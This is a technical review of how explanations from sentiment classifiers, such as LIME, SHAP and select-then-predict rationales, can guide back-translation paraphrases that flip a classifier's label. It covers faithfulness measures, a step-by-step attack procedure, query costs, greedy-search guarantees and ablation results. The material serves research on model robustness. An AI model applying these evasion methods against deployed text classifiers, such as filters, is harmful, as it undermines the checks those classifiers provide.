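# Using a sentiment classifier's extracted rationales to find paraphrases that change its prediction

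## Rationales, sentiment classifiers and adversarial paraphrases

A sentiment classifier is a program that sorts text by the opinion it expresses, most often into positive and negative. Some classifiers also mark the words behind each prediction. For example, one might highlight "dull" and "overlong" in a film review it labels negative. Researchers call the marked words an extracted rationale. These words help people check the model, but they can also show an attacker which words to change. The attacker can paraphrase them, for instance by translating them into another language and back (back-translation), and look for a version that means the same to people but gets a different label from the classifier. How much the rationale helps the attacker depends on whether the model actually relied on the marked words, and on what else the attacker can observe.

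The classifier outputs a label and a probability. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives examples from film reviews. Its example model gives "positive" a probability of 0.91 for "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", and "negative" 0.95 for "we never feel anything for these characters". It gives the correct label, negative, only 0.18 for "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", so it misclassifies that sentence. With two labels, the model predicts the one with a probability above 0.5. An attacker has to lower the correct label's probability below 0.5, which is presumably easier from 0.55 than from 0.95.

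Most experiments use the same few collections of reviews. SST-2 (from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and MR (also known as Rotten Tomatoes) both consist of short extracts from film reviews, usually a sentence long. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) tested on versions with 872 and 1,066 items, respectively. IMDB has 50,000 full-length film reviews, half for training and half for testing. Yelp has customers' reviews of restaurants and other businesses. The beer reviews come from the website BeerAdvocate and have separate ratings for qualities such as appearance and smell. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that give rationales, includes 2,000 long film reviews in which people marked the passages that support the label. A long review usually repeats its opinion in several places, whereas the sentiment of a single sentence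 may depend on one adjective.

### Two sources of rationales

Some rationales come from a separate calculation after the model makes its prediction. The calculation gives each input word a score, called an attribution, that estimates how much the word contributed to that prediction.

The simplest version is leave-one-out deletion, which removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the change. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For the most accurate of the three, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" scored highest. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them. One was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence whose correct label is negative. A word's score therefore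 describes its effect in a particular model and sentence, which can differ from its usual meaning.

Deleting words one at a time can miss words that matter. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either word may change the prediction little because the other is still there. Two popular methods address this by removing words in groups. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words missing and collects the classifier's prediction for each copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its attribution.

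SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one. A word's attribution is the change in the output when that word arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For a text with the set of words $N$, of size $n$, the attribution of word $i$ is

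$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's expected output given only the words in $S$. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million such subsets, so in practice people estimate the values. Kernel SHAP does so with a regression much like LIME's but with different weights.

Gradient methods instead use the model's internal workings. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how sharply the output responds to small changes in those numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral starting point (usually all zeros for text) to the actual input.

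All of these methods give each word a score, but a rationale is a set of words, so researchers usually keep the $k$ words with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the rationales that people marked in the same dataset.

The other source of rationales is a model that cannot predict without one. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the first widely used design of this kind, now known as a select-then-predict model. A selector takes in the whole text $x$ and outputs a mask $m$, a string of ones and zeros with one digit per word. Applying the mask to the text leaves the rationale,

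$$z = m \odot x,$$

in which the words with a one remain and the rest drop out. A predictor $C$ receives only the rationale and outputs the prediction $C(z)$. (Names vary: the selector is also a generator, extractor or rationalizer, and Lei and colleagues called the predictor an encoder.)

Nobody has to tell the selector which words are right. Lei and colleagues trained both parts together on the reviewers' ratings alone, with a penalty of

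$$\lambda_1 \sum_t m_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |m_t - m_{t-1}|.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the rationale short, and the $\lambda_2$ term favours phrases over scattered words. For a beer rated five stars for appearance, the model should pick out something like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In tests on appearance, 96% of the selected words were in sentences that people had tagged as about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that used attention weights, which a network assigns to words as it combines them.

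Select-then-predict models are still in use. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) built them from BERT, a language model from 2018, and set them to keep about 10% of each IMDB review. They argue that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients can mark words that did not matter to the prediction, whereas a select-then-predict model guarantees that its predictor used only the selected words.

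That guarantee is limited because the selector still processes the whole text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selector could choose a label itself and encode it in the positions of the selected words, for example by selecting words near the start for "positive" and near the end for "negative". To test whether masks carry such information, they trained a separate classifier on the mask alone, without the words. On IMDB it matched the decisions of a model of Lei and colleagues' design 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that this does not prove the predictor used the signal. An attacker who changes a word outside the rationale can still change which words the selector picks, and thereby the prediction.

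### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually relied on, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for keeping the two apart. They also argue against asking people to rate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short of the full model leaves something out. Plausibility is of little use to an attacker, because rewording a word that the model ignored will not change the prediction, however convincing that word seems to people.

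DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of faithfulness, both of which only require running the model again. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full text, and keep that label fixed throughout. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus z),$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(z),$$

where $x \setminus z$ is the text without the rationale and $z$ is the rationale on its own. Suppose a model gives a review 0.91 for "positive", 0.50 once the rationale is gone, and 0.88 when only the rationale is left. Comprehensiveness is 0.41 and sufficiency is 0.03. Both point to a faithful rationale, because high comprehensiveness is good and so, confusingly, is *low* sufficiency.

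On the ERASER movie reviews, the words a reader would have marked were not the best guide to the words the model needed. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages people had marked, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, 0.19 against 0.13, with 0.06 for random scores.

People also do not always agree on which words are relevant. Tropeano and colleagues asked four annotators to mark the relevant words and found agreement of 0.39 on SST-2 and 0.33 on Rotten Tomatoes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Both figures come from only three shared texts per dataset. DeYoung and colleagues found much higher agreement on their movie reviews, 0.71, but they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which probably inflates the figure.

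Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so both measures should be used with care. The review containing both "superb" and "wonderful" suggests how this can happen. A rationale with just one of those words may support the prediction well enough to score well on sufficiency, but score poorly on comprehensiveness because the other word remains when it is deleted. Comprehensiveness seems more relevant to an attacker, since it measures what happens when the marked words are removed.

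The other problem is that deletion produces strange text. A model may lose confidence because the sentence has become gibberish, not because it lost the decisive word. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) therefore adds "soft" versions of both measures, which randomly blank out parts of each word's numerical representation, in proportion to the word's importance, instead of removing whole words. Paraphrasing also differs from deletion because it replaces the removed words with others of similar meaning. High comprehensiveness is therefore a reason to expect that rewording the rationale will change the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee it.

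### Adversarial paraphrases

A rewording $x'$ of a correctly classified text $x$ is an adversarial paraphrase if it changes the classifier's prediction but not the label a person would give. Suppose a classifier labels "a gripping film" positive and "a film that won't let you go" negative, perhaps because of the "won't". Readers would take both as praise, so the second is an adversarial paraphrase of the first. Changing "gripping" to "tedious" would not produce an adversarial paraphrase, because it reverses the sentiment and the classifier should change its prediction.

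A paraphrase should preserve the original text's meaning as well as its label, and preserving meaning is the stricter requirement. For example, "a gripping film about sharks" and "a gripping film about whales" get the same label but have different meanings.

Software can easily check whether a paraphrase changes the classifier's prediction, but not whether a person would still give it the same label. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey of attacks that modify individual words or characters, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain that many attacks look for synonyms among words with similar numerical representations. But these words include opposites such as "fast" and "slow", because opposites appear in similar contexts. The researchers concluded that people were still the best judges of whether two texts meant the same.

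Some attacks preserve a text's correct label without paraphrasing it. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) added "The tea looks horrible." to a positive beer review. This leaves the opinion of the beer unchanged but adds a new claim, so results for such attacks may not apply to paraphrases.

### What an attacker can see

The victim model is the model under attack, and a query is one request to it for a prediction. Attackers differ in what they can see. The explanation has its own row in the table below because a service could show it with either probabilities or only the predicted label.

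| What the attacker sees | How to find the influential words |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Gradients, at the cost of one pass forward and one pass back through the model |
| Probabilities | Leave-one-out deletion, LIME or Kernel SHAP, with one query per altered text |
| Labels only | LIME on yes-or-no answers, or a surrogate model |
| The explanation | Read the marked words; no extra queries |

An attacker with "white-box" access can see the model's weights, while one with "black-box" access can see only its outputs. A surrogate is a model that the attacker owns and studies in place of the victim, hoping that the two have similar weaknesses. LIME can work from labels because Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output to be either a probability or a yes or no. But if every altered copy of the text gets the same label as the original, LIME can't learn anything from them.

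Withholding the rationale does not necessarily keep it secret, because an attacker who sees probabilities can rank the words by querying the classifier. Leave-one-out deletion takes 21 queries for a 20-word sentence, and LIME takes 5,000 at the setting Ribeiro and colleagues used in a timing example. An explanation should help an attacker most when they otherwise see only labels.

### Measuring an attack

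Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version. After-attack accuracy is the victim's accuracy on the whole test set once the attack is over. Say a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 reviews right and an attack flips 630 of those. The success rate is 630 out of 900, or 70%, and after-attack accuracy is 270 out of 1,000, or 27%. In general,

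$$\text{after-attack accuracy} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}).$$

Some papers, including that of Chen and colleagues, report the drop in accuracy instead, which here would be 63 percentage points.

These figures don't take the human label into account unless somebody has checked it. Roth and colleagues note that loosening the constraints on rewording raises the success rate but produces worse adversarial examples, so a high rate may just mean that the attack was allowed to change the text's meaning.

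The share of words changed roughly measures how much the new text differs from the old one. When an attack swaps words one for one, the share is the number of swaps divided by the length of the text. Back-translation also adds, drops and reorders words, so it makes more sense to count the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other. Either way, the result is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because a good paraphrase may replace half the words in a sentence, and inserting a single "not" can reverse what the sentence means.

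The last measure is the number of queries per text, including those used to rank the words and those used to test paraphrases. It matters because a service can charge for queries, limit them or detect when one user sends hundreds of versions of the same review.

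## How the attack works and why a rationale should help it

Published work tests the parts of this attack separately, though two studies come close to testing the whole attack. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, used LIME to find the words behind a prediction, but replaced them with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, instead of translating them. Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, back-translated phrases from SST-2 sentences and tested the results on the classifier. Their program, MAYA, chooses phrases using a parser, which splits a sentence into its grammatical parts, rather than an explanation of the prediction.

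The full attack would go like this:

1. Get the rationale for a review that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Merge the marked words into contiguous spans.
3. Translate each span, or the sentence around it, into several pivot languages and back. Keep the $n$ best outputs from each pivot.
4. Put each output into the review in place of the original wording.
5. Discard versions with bad grammar or a changed meaning.
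6. Send the remaining versions to the victim model.
7. Stop if one of them flips the label. Otherwise keep the most promising version and repeat with the next span.

Step 2 merges marked words because translation software handles isolated words badly. LIME might mark "absolute", "delight" and "watch" but skip the "to" between them. An attacker can join marks that are only a word or two apart, then extend the span to the edges of the nearest phrase. Select-then-predict models need less merging if their training penalises scattered words, as Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's did. Merging also dilutes the rationale with words that contributed little to the prediction or even counted against it.

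Longer spans give the translator more freedom but also more room to change the meaning. Lei, Cao and colleagues therefore limited how much of the parse tree their program, PLAT, could rewrite at once (*Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, 2022). On Yelp reviews, 40% of the phrases it attacked were noun phrases, and adjective and verb phrases made up about 17% each.

### Generating paraphrases

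Back-translation rewords text partly because languages arrange their sentences differently. Machine translation often fails to preserve a sentence's structure, and *destroR* (2025), which attacks Bangla classifiers, uses this flaw to get more varied paraphrases.

A translation program typically builds its output word by word and keeps several promising versions, called beams. Users normally see only the best one. The attack in *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) uses the top few beams from two translation systems, with Czech and Spanish as the intermediate languages. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) takes the ten most probable back-translations of each sentence, but only as a baseline for a different paraphraser, which did much better.

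Several pivot languages are better than one. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025), a comparison of ways to generate extra training data for emotion classifiers, reports that using a single pivot severely limits the number of paraphrases and that translation quality varies by language. One of its setups used ten pivots, including Hindi, Finnish and Japanese, chosen partly because they differ enough from English. It also notes that translation models tend to favour common words. This is probably bad for an attacker, because a classifier is likely to have learned the common ways to praise a film better than the rare ones.

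The pivot also gives a way to score paraphrases. Nie (2019), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a blog post about a paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, traces the idea to work by Bannard and Callison-Burch in 2005. If two English phrases can both translate into the same French phrase, one can assume that they mean the same. Write $x$ for the original, $x'$ for the paraphrase and $f$ for a possible translation. The probability of getting $x'$ from $x$ is then

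$$p(x' \mid x) = \sum_f p(f \mid x)\, p(x' \mid f).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "an absolute delight to watch" has two French translations, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The first translates back into English as "a real pleasure to see" with probability 0.05, and the second does so with probability 0.30. The paraphrase's score is $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.15$. A paraphrase scores well if it is a likely back-translation of a likely translation, and several translations can add to its score.

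The formula assumes that, given the translation, the back-translation doesn't depend on the original. The second translator receives only the French, so any distinction that French doesn't make is lost. For example, "a historic performance" can come back as "a historical performance", which is no longer praise, because "historique" covers both words. The formula doesn't detect this change because each translation is correct.

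Raw probabilities are also hard to compare between sentences. A phrase with many natural paraphrases spreads its probability thinly, so each one scores low even if all are good. Nie explains that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin corrected for this by dividing by the probability of getting the original back:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{p(x' \mid x)}{p(x \mid x)}\right).$$

If "an absolute delight to watch" comes back unchanged with probability 0.20 and as "a real pleasure to see" with probability 0.15, the paraphrase scores 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. The attack accepts paraphrases that score above a set threshold and tries them on the model one after another.

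With several pivots, the software can average the probabilities each one gives the next English word. This favours wordings that all the pivots support, which should help preserve the meaning. An attacker who wants an unusual wording might do better to keep the pivots separate. The scores also require access to the translation model's probabilities. Chen, Su and Wei used Baidu's online translator for back-translation and a separate program to compare meanings.

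### Translating the phrase alone or in context

The attacker can translate just the marked span or the whole sentence. Translating only the span leaves every other word unchanged, so the edit is small, and if the label flips, the span's new wording must be the cause. But a fragment gives the translator little context. "Drags" by itself could be a verb or a plural noun, and a noun phrase may come back as a full sentence that doesn't fit the gap.

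In an example from Lei, Cao and colleagues, a Yelp reviewer complained that the quality of a restaurant's food "has really plummeted over the past year". MAYA, which paraphrases each phrase separately, turned this into "has really last year was a big one for the fall". This changed the classifier's label to positive, but the sentence no longer makes sense. MAYA checks grammar, but the check evidently didn't filter this out.

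Translating the whole sentence solves the fitting problem but creates two others. The translator may reword parts outside the rationale, and then the attacker is no longer testing the rationale. It may also move words around, so the attacker needs a separate program to match words between the two versions and find what became of the marked ones. The attacker can skip the matching and accept the whole new sentence, but this loses much of the precision the rationale was meant to provide.

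PLAT instead deletes the phrase and has a language model fill the gap using the words on either side. In human comparisons on Yelp, annotators found PLAT's output more fluent in 45% of cases and MAYA's in 26%. PLAT's version of the restaurant complaint was "has also somewhat plummeted over the past year", which is readable and still negative, though milder. The drawback is that the language model isn't given the original phrase, as back-translation is, so its replacement may fit the surrounding words but mean something else entirely.

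### Filtering and searching

The attacker should filter candidates before sending them to the victim model, because the filters can run on the attacker's own computer and may save queries. MAYA requires that a candidate have no more grammar mistakes than the original, and selects similar candidates using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, allowed up to 15 paraphrases per sentence and required a similarity of at least 0.75, where 1 means identical. For word changes, they also used a language model to check that the new text was about as probable as the old.

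Similarity measures can let opposites through, so PLAT has a filter aimed at the label instead. It uses a language model trained separately on the texts of each class, such as positive and negative reviews, and compares how likely the new phrase is under each. If $L_y$ is the likelihood under the correct class and $L_{\tilde y}$ the likelihood under another, PLAT keeps a phrase only if

$$\frac{L_y}{\max_{\tilde y \neq y} L_{\tilde y}} \ge 1.$$

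However, such a filter is itself a kind of sentiment classifier. The attacker wants phrases that people consider positive but the victim does not classify as positive. If the filter makes the same mistakes as the victim, it will discard those phrases. It therefore works best when its errors differ from the victim's, but nothing in its design ensures that they do.

If no single paraphrase flips the label, the attacker has to combine changes. Three spans with 15 paraphrases each, plus the option of leaving each span alone, give $16^3 = 4{,}096$ combinations. A greedy search needs at most 45 queries. It tries the 15 paraphrases of the first span, keeps the one that lowers the correct label's probability most, and does the same for the next span. PLAT works this way, starting with the most important phrase. MAYA tries all the phrases, makes the best change, and repeats.

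Greedy search needs probabilities to measure partial progress. An attacker who sees only labels sees the same label after every failed attempt. For single-word replacements, Chen, Su and Wei's labels-only version instead keeps the altered text least similar to the original, on the theory that it is closest to flipping the prediction. That may be true, but it also moves the text further from its original meaning. An attacker can also measure progress on surrogate models. Chiramal and Soh tried their synonyms on several and looked for versions that fooled at least half.

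### A worked example

The sentence and scores in this example are invented. A classifier gives "The plot drags, but the two leads are an absolute delight to watch" a probability of 0.91 for positive, and the service marks the last five words as the rationale. Deleting those words lowers the probability to 0.38, so comprehensiveness is 0.53. Keeping only those words gives 0.95, so sufficiency is −0.04. Sufficiency is negative because the phrase alone scores higher than the full sentence, which includes a complaint about the plot.

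The attacker translates "an absolute delight to watch" through three pivots and keeps five outputs from each, which makes 15 candidates. Three of them are:

| New ending | Probability of "positive" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "a real pleasure to see" | 0.84 | No flip |
| "simply a treat to look at" | 0.44 | Flip, with the meaning kept |
| "almost too much to watch" | 0.22 | Flip, but the meaning changed |

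The attacker rejects the last candidate because "almost too much to watch" isn't praise. An automatic filter might have accepted it, since it is grammatical and shares two words with the original. A program that picks the candidate with the lowest probability of "positive" would even choose it over the adversarial paraphrase. This is a general problem with that rule, because the easiest way to lower the probability is to say something less positive. MAYA instead chooses the successful candidate most similar to the original, which is safer but depends on the similarity measure.

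With the rationale, the attack takes at most 15 queries, not counting the one for the original sentence. Without it, the attacker could first delete each of the 13 words in turn, which adds 13 queries for a total of 28. In a 230-word review, the same approach would take 245. The rationale therefore saves a little under half the queries for the short sentence and 94% for the long review.

The saving depends on how many paraphrases the attacker tries. PLAT generated 5,000 candidates for each phrase and queried the victim with every one that passed its filter. Lei, Cao and colleagues found that PLAT's success rate began to level off at around 500 candidates. With 500 candidates, ranking the words would take 230 of 730 queries (32%) for the long review and under 3% for the short sentence.

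An attacker can rank phrases instead of words. PLAT does this with a version of leave-one-out deletion, which takes one query per phrase. Ranking may not be worthwhile on short texts. When Chen, Su and Wei restricted MAYA to phrases, it averaged just 26 queries per successful attack on SST-2 sentences, although it succeeded on only 52% of them. A rationale should save the most queries on long reviews, if the attacker tests few paraphrases.

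### Why changing the rationale should flip the label

The reason to target the rationale is easiest to see in a linear model, which adds up a fixed contribution from each word. The sum is in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Log-odds are 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and positive when $p$ is higher.

Call the log-odds of the full review its margin, $M$, and the total contribution of the rationale $c$. If a paraphrase contributes $c'$ instead, the new log-odds are $M - c + c'$. The label flips when this falls below zero, that is, when

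$$c' < c - M.$$

In the example, the margin is $\ln(0.91/0.09) = 2.31$. Without the rationale, the log-odds are $\ln(0.38/0.62) = -0.49$, so the rationale contributes 2.80. A neutral paraphrase contributes nothing, which leaves the sentence at −0.49 and flips the label. Any paraphrase that contributes less than 0.49, about 17% of the original's contribution, also flips it. If the model is linear, "simply a treat to look at" contributes 0.25 and flips the label, while "a real pleasure to see" contributes 2.15, far too much to flip it.

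We can use the sufficiency figure to calculate how much the other words contribute. The rationale alone has log-odds of $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$. Its words contribute 2.80 of this, and the remaining 0.14 is the model's starting value before it adds any words. The other eight words contribute −0.63 in total, presumably mostly because of "drags", which brings the log-odds for the full text down to 2.31. Making those words neutral would therefore raise the probability of "positive". To flip the label by rewording them, the attacker would need a paraphrase of "the plot drags" that counts for an extra 2.31 against the film. That is much harder than finding a way to praise the actors that the model doesn't recognise as praise.

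In a linear model, a neutral paraphrase flips the label exactly when deleting the rationale does. Comprehensiveness alone doesn't determine whether this happens. Suppose deletion lowers the predicted probability from 0.75 to 0.45 for one review and from 0.99 to 0.69 for another. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 for both, but only the first label flips. The second rationale contributes more, 3.80 in log-odds against 1.30, but the margin for that review is 4.60. An attacker should therefore choose reviews where the rationale's contribution exceeds the margin.

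When no single span contributes enough to change the prediction, an attacker can neutralise several, starting with those that contribute most. In a linear model, this order requires the fewest changes if every span has a neutral paraphrase.

### Where the argument breaks down

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because a competent classifier should recognise the sentiment of the paraphrase too. The attacker needs to know $c - c'$, the difference in contribution between the original wording and its best available paraphrase, but a rationale shows at most $c$. Suppose "delight" contributes 2.0 and its least positive paraphrase 1.8, while "gripping" contributes 1.0 and has a paraphrase that contributes −0.1. A rationale would rank "delight" first, but rewording "gripping" lowers the score by 1.1 and rewording "delight" lowers it by only 0.2. The words that contribute most to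 the score may well be ones whose synonyms the model has also learned, since strong praise is common in its training data.

A rewording can also change the prediction through the words it adds. Lei, Wu and colleagues show a glowing review of a dog groomer that a classifier labelled positive with 100% probability. Their attack changed one remark about the price, from "cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" to "cheaper than some of the big names below", and the classifier then labelled the review negative with 100% probability. Few readers would have picked the price as the main reason for the original label, and a good explanation method might or might not have. But deleting words from the review could not have shown the effect of words that weren't yet in it.

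Real classifiers aren't linear either, so a word's contribution depends on the words around it. One common cause is max pooling. In a convolutional network for text, filters respond to short windows of words, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. In the earlier review with both "superb" and "wonderful", a filter for praise might respond at 2.0 to the first and 1.8 to the second. Neutralising "superb" alone would lower the result by only 0.2, and neutralising "wonderful" alone would do nothing, but neutralising both would remove the full 2.0. A rationale with just one of the two words would be of little use. This problem is more likely in long reviews, where a rationale also saves the most queries.

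A rationale also goes out of date after the first span changes, because it explains the prediction for the original text and the remaining words may now contribute differently. Lei, Wu and colleagues had a similar problem with gradients. They used gradients to choose which words to replace, but not to paraphrase whole sentences, because a paraphrase can change the number of words and the old gradients may then belong to the wrong positions. The attacker avoids this problem if the service returns a new rationale with every prediction, but has to rely on old information after the first change if the service shows the rationale only once.

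Finally, the attacker may not need the explanation, because some substitutes for it need fewer queries than ranking words by deletion. Chen, Su and Wei trained a second program to predict which of MAYA's candidates would work best, using a surrogate of the same type as the victim. Against BERT on SST-2, this cut the average number of queries from 71 to 18, with a success rate of 94%. A version that used only labels needed 22 queries and did about as well. Both results are for short sentences and a 2018 model. Chen, Su and Wei call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture, but they got similar results when they trained the program on BERT and attacked RoBERTa, a related model. A good surrogate can therefore provide much of the help that an explanation would, even when the attacker sees only labels.

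### Guarantees for greedy attacks

Lei, Wu and colleagues also asked how close a greedy attack comes to the best possible one. In their setup, the attacker can change at most $m$ positions in a text. Each position holds a word or a sentence and has a fixed list of replacements. For a set of positions $S$, let $g(S)$ be the highest score the attacker can get for the wrong label by changing only those positions. The attacker wants the set of $m$ positions with the highest $g(S)$.

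Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Brute force fails because a 13-word sentence with 14 possible replacements for each word has $15^{13}$ versions, or about two quadrillion. If a rationale marks the right five words, changing only those cuts the number to 759,375, which is much smaller but still far too many to query.

Some earlier attacks avoided the difficulty with a linear approximation, computing the gradient once and assuming that the model would keep responding at the same rate. Under that assumption, $g(S)$ is a sum of separate weights, one for each position, and the attacker can take the $m$ largest. This is the linear argument again, except that each weight measures the gain from the best replacement instead of the loss from deletion. Lei, Wu and colleagues explain that the approximation fails in practice because a network's rate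 of response can change abruptly and because the numerical representations of synonyms can be far apart. On Yelp reviews, the gradient method flipped 9% of a convolutional network's predictions, compared with 45% for a greedy search that tested the replacements. A combined method, which used gradients only to shortlist five words at a time and then tested combinations of replacements, flipped 56%. This suggests that a rationale may also be more useful as a shortlist of words to test than as the final choice of words to replace.

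Their guarantee for greedy search requires that $g$ be submodular, meaning that returns diminish. Changing a given position must help at least as much when the attacker has changed few other positions as when they have changed more:

$$g(X \cup \{i\}) - g(X) \ge g(Y \cup \{i\}) - g(Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \subseteq Y \text{ and } i \notin Y.$$

If this holds, a greedy attacker who always adds the position with the largest gain achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. That may not be enough to flip the label. Suppose the score is in log-odds and the best set of changes would gain 2.80 against a margin of 2.31. The greedy attacker is guaranteed only $(1 - 1/e) \times 2.80 \approx 1.77$, which is less than the margin. The best set would have to gain about 3.7 for the greedy attacker to be guaranteed a flip.

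Lei, Wu and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks:

- The first is a convolutional network without dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) or the final step that turns scores into probabilities. Its windows must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and every replacement must leave each filter's response to a word at least as strong as before.
- The second is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, positive weights, and an activation function that never decreases and is concave, meaning that it flattens out as its input grows. This excludes the popular ReLU function, which is flat at first and then rises.

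The classifiers people use are far from meeting these conditions. The recurrent network in the paper's experiments had 512 hidden units, and BERT has an entirely different design. The paper reasonably presents the theorems as evidence that submodularity is a natural assumption, but the 63% figure hasn't been proven for attacks on real sentiment classifiers.

The theorem for convolutional networks also fits attacks on rationales poorly. It covers replacements that *strengthen* the filters' responses and so add evidence for the wrong label. Paraphrasing a rationale mainly removes evidence for the correct label, and then returns can increase. Suppose the review with "superb" and "wonderful" also contains two other words of praise that each contribute 0.3 through filters of their own. A greedy attacker who can neutralise two words will compare gains of 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and pick the two other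 words for a total gain of 0.6. Neutralising "superb" and "wonderful" together would have gained 2.0, so greedy search gets 30% of the best result here. Leave-one-out deletion leads to the same mistake.

SHAP would do better here because it averages each word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. It gives "superb" 1.1 and "wonderful" 0.9, compared with 0.3 for each of the others, so the two highest-scoring words are the right pair to attack. A displayed explanation could therefore give the attacker information that the deletion ranking misses, and that would take many more queries than deletion does to find without the explanation.

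## Experiments on choosing words by explanation

An explanation is useful to an attacker if rewriting the words it marks works better than rewriting other words. The usual test is an ablation, which compares the full attack with a version missing one part. The full attack replaces words in order of their influence on the prediction, and the other version picks words at random but replaces them in the same way. Four papers report this comparison, and ranking the words raised the success rate by anywhere from 4 to more than 70 percentage points. All four attacks swap single words for synonyms, so the results may not hold for attacks that rewrite whole phrases.

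### Ranked order against random order

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, found the largest effect. Their attack, TextFooler, ranks words by leave-one-out deletion. If deleting a word flips the prediction to another label, TextFooler also adds the rise in that label's score to the word's score, which moves the word up the list.

TextFooler then works through the list, skipping common words such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, as measured by an automatic similarity score, and tests the rest on the victim model. If any flip the label, the attack picks the one of those closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most and moves on to the next word.

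This cut BERT's accuracy on MR sentences from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three words in a 20-word sentence. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The attack's success rate was therefore 87% with the ranking and 21% without it. The gaps were similar on two other tasks. Accuracy after the attack was 12.5% with the ranking and 80.8% without it for sorting news articles by topic, and 4.0% with it and 59.2% without it for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues describe the difference as more than 45%, which understates gaps of 55 to 68 points.

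The effect is much smaller in *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), where the attacker sees only labels and ranks words by fitting LIME to them. With a budget of 1,000 queries against BERT, the attack succeeded on 39.3% of MR sentences when it followed LIME's order and on 30.1% when it chose words at random. On SST-2 the rates were 36.5% and 32.1%, a gap of 4.4 points, although the paper's text gives it as 6.

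*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) tested full-length reviews and also found a small effect. Its attack on BERT flipped 96.4% of IMDB predictions when it chose words by ranking and 90.5% when it chose them in random order. On Yelp the rates were 92.6% and 87.3%. Across these and a third dataset, the average gap is 5.8 points, though the paper reports 7. But the random version changed far more of the text. In an IMDB review of average length (215 words), it changed about 29 words instead of 16 (13.3% compared with 7.5%). It used slightly fewer queries, 508 instead of 563, because it skipped the ranking step.

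The last ablation concerns named-entity recognition, which is labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) adapted TextFooler to change the words around a name but not the name itself. In one example, changing "bought" to "purchased" after "The Republic of China" leaves only "China" labelled as a place. The attack made BERT mislabel 37.3% of names completely with the ranking, but only 9.5% without it.

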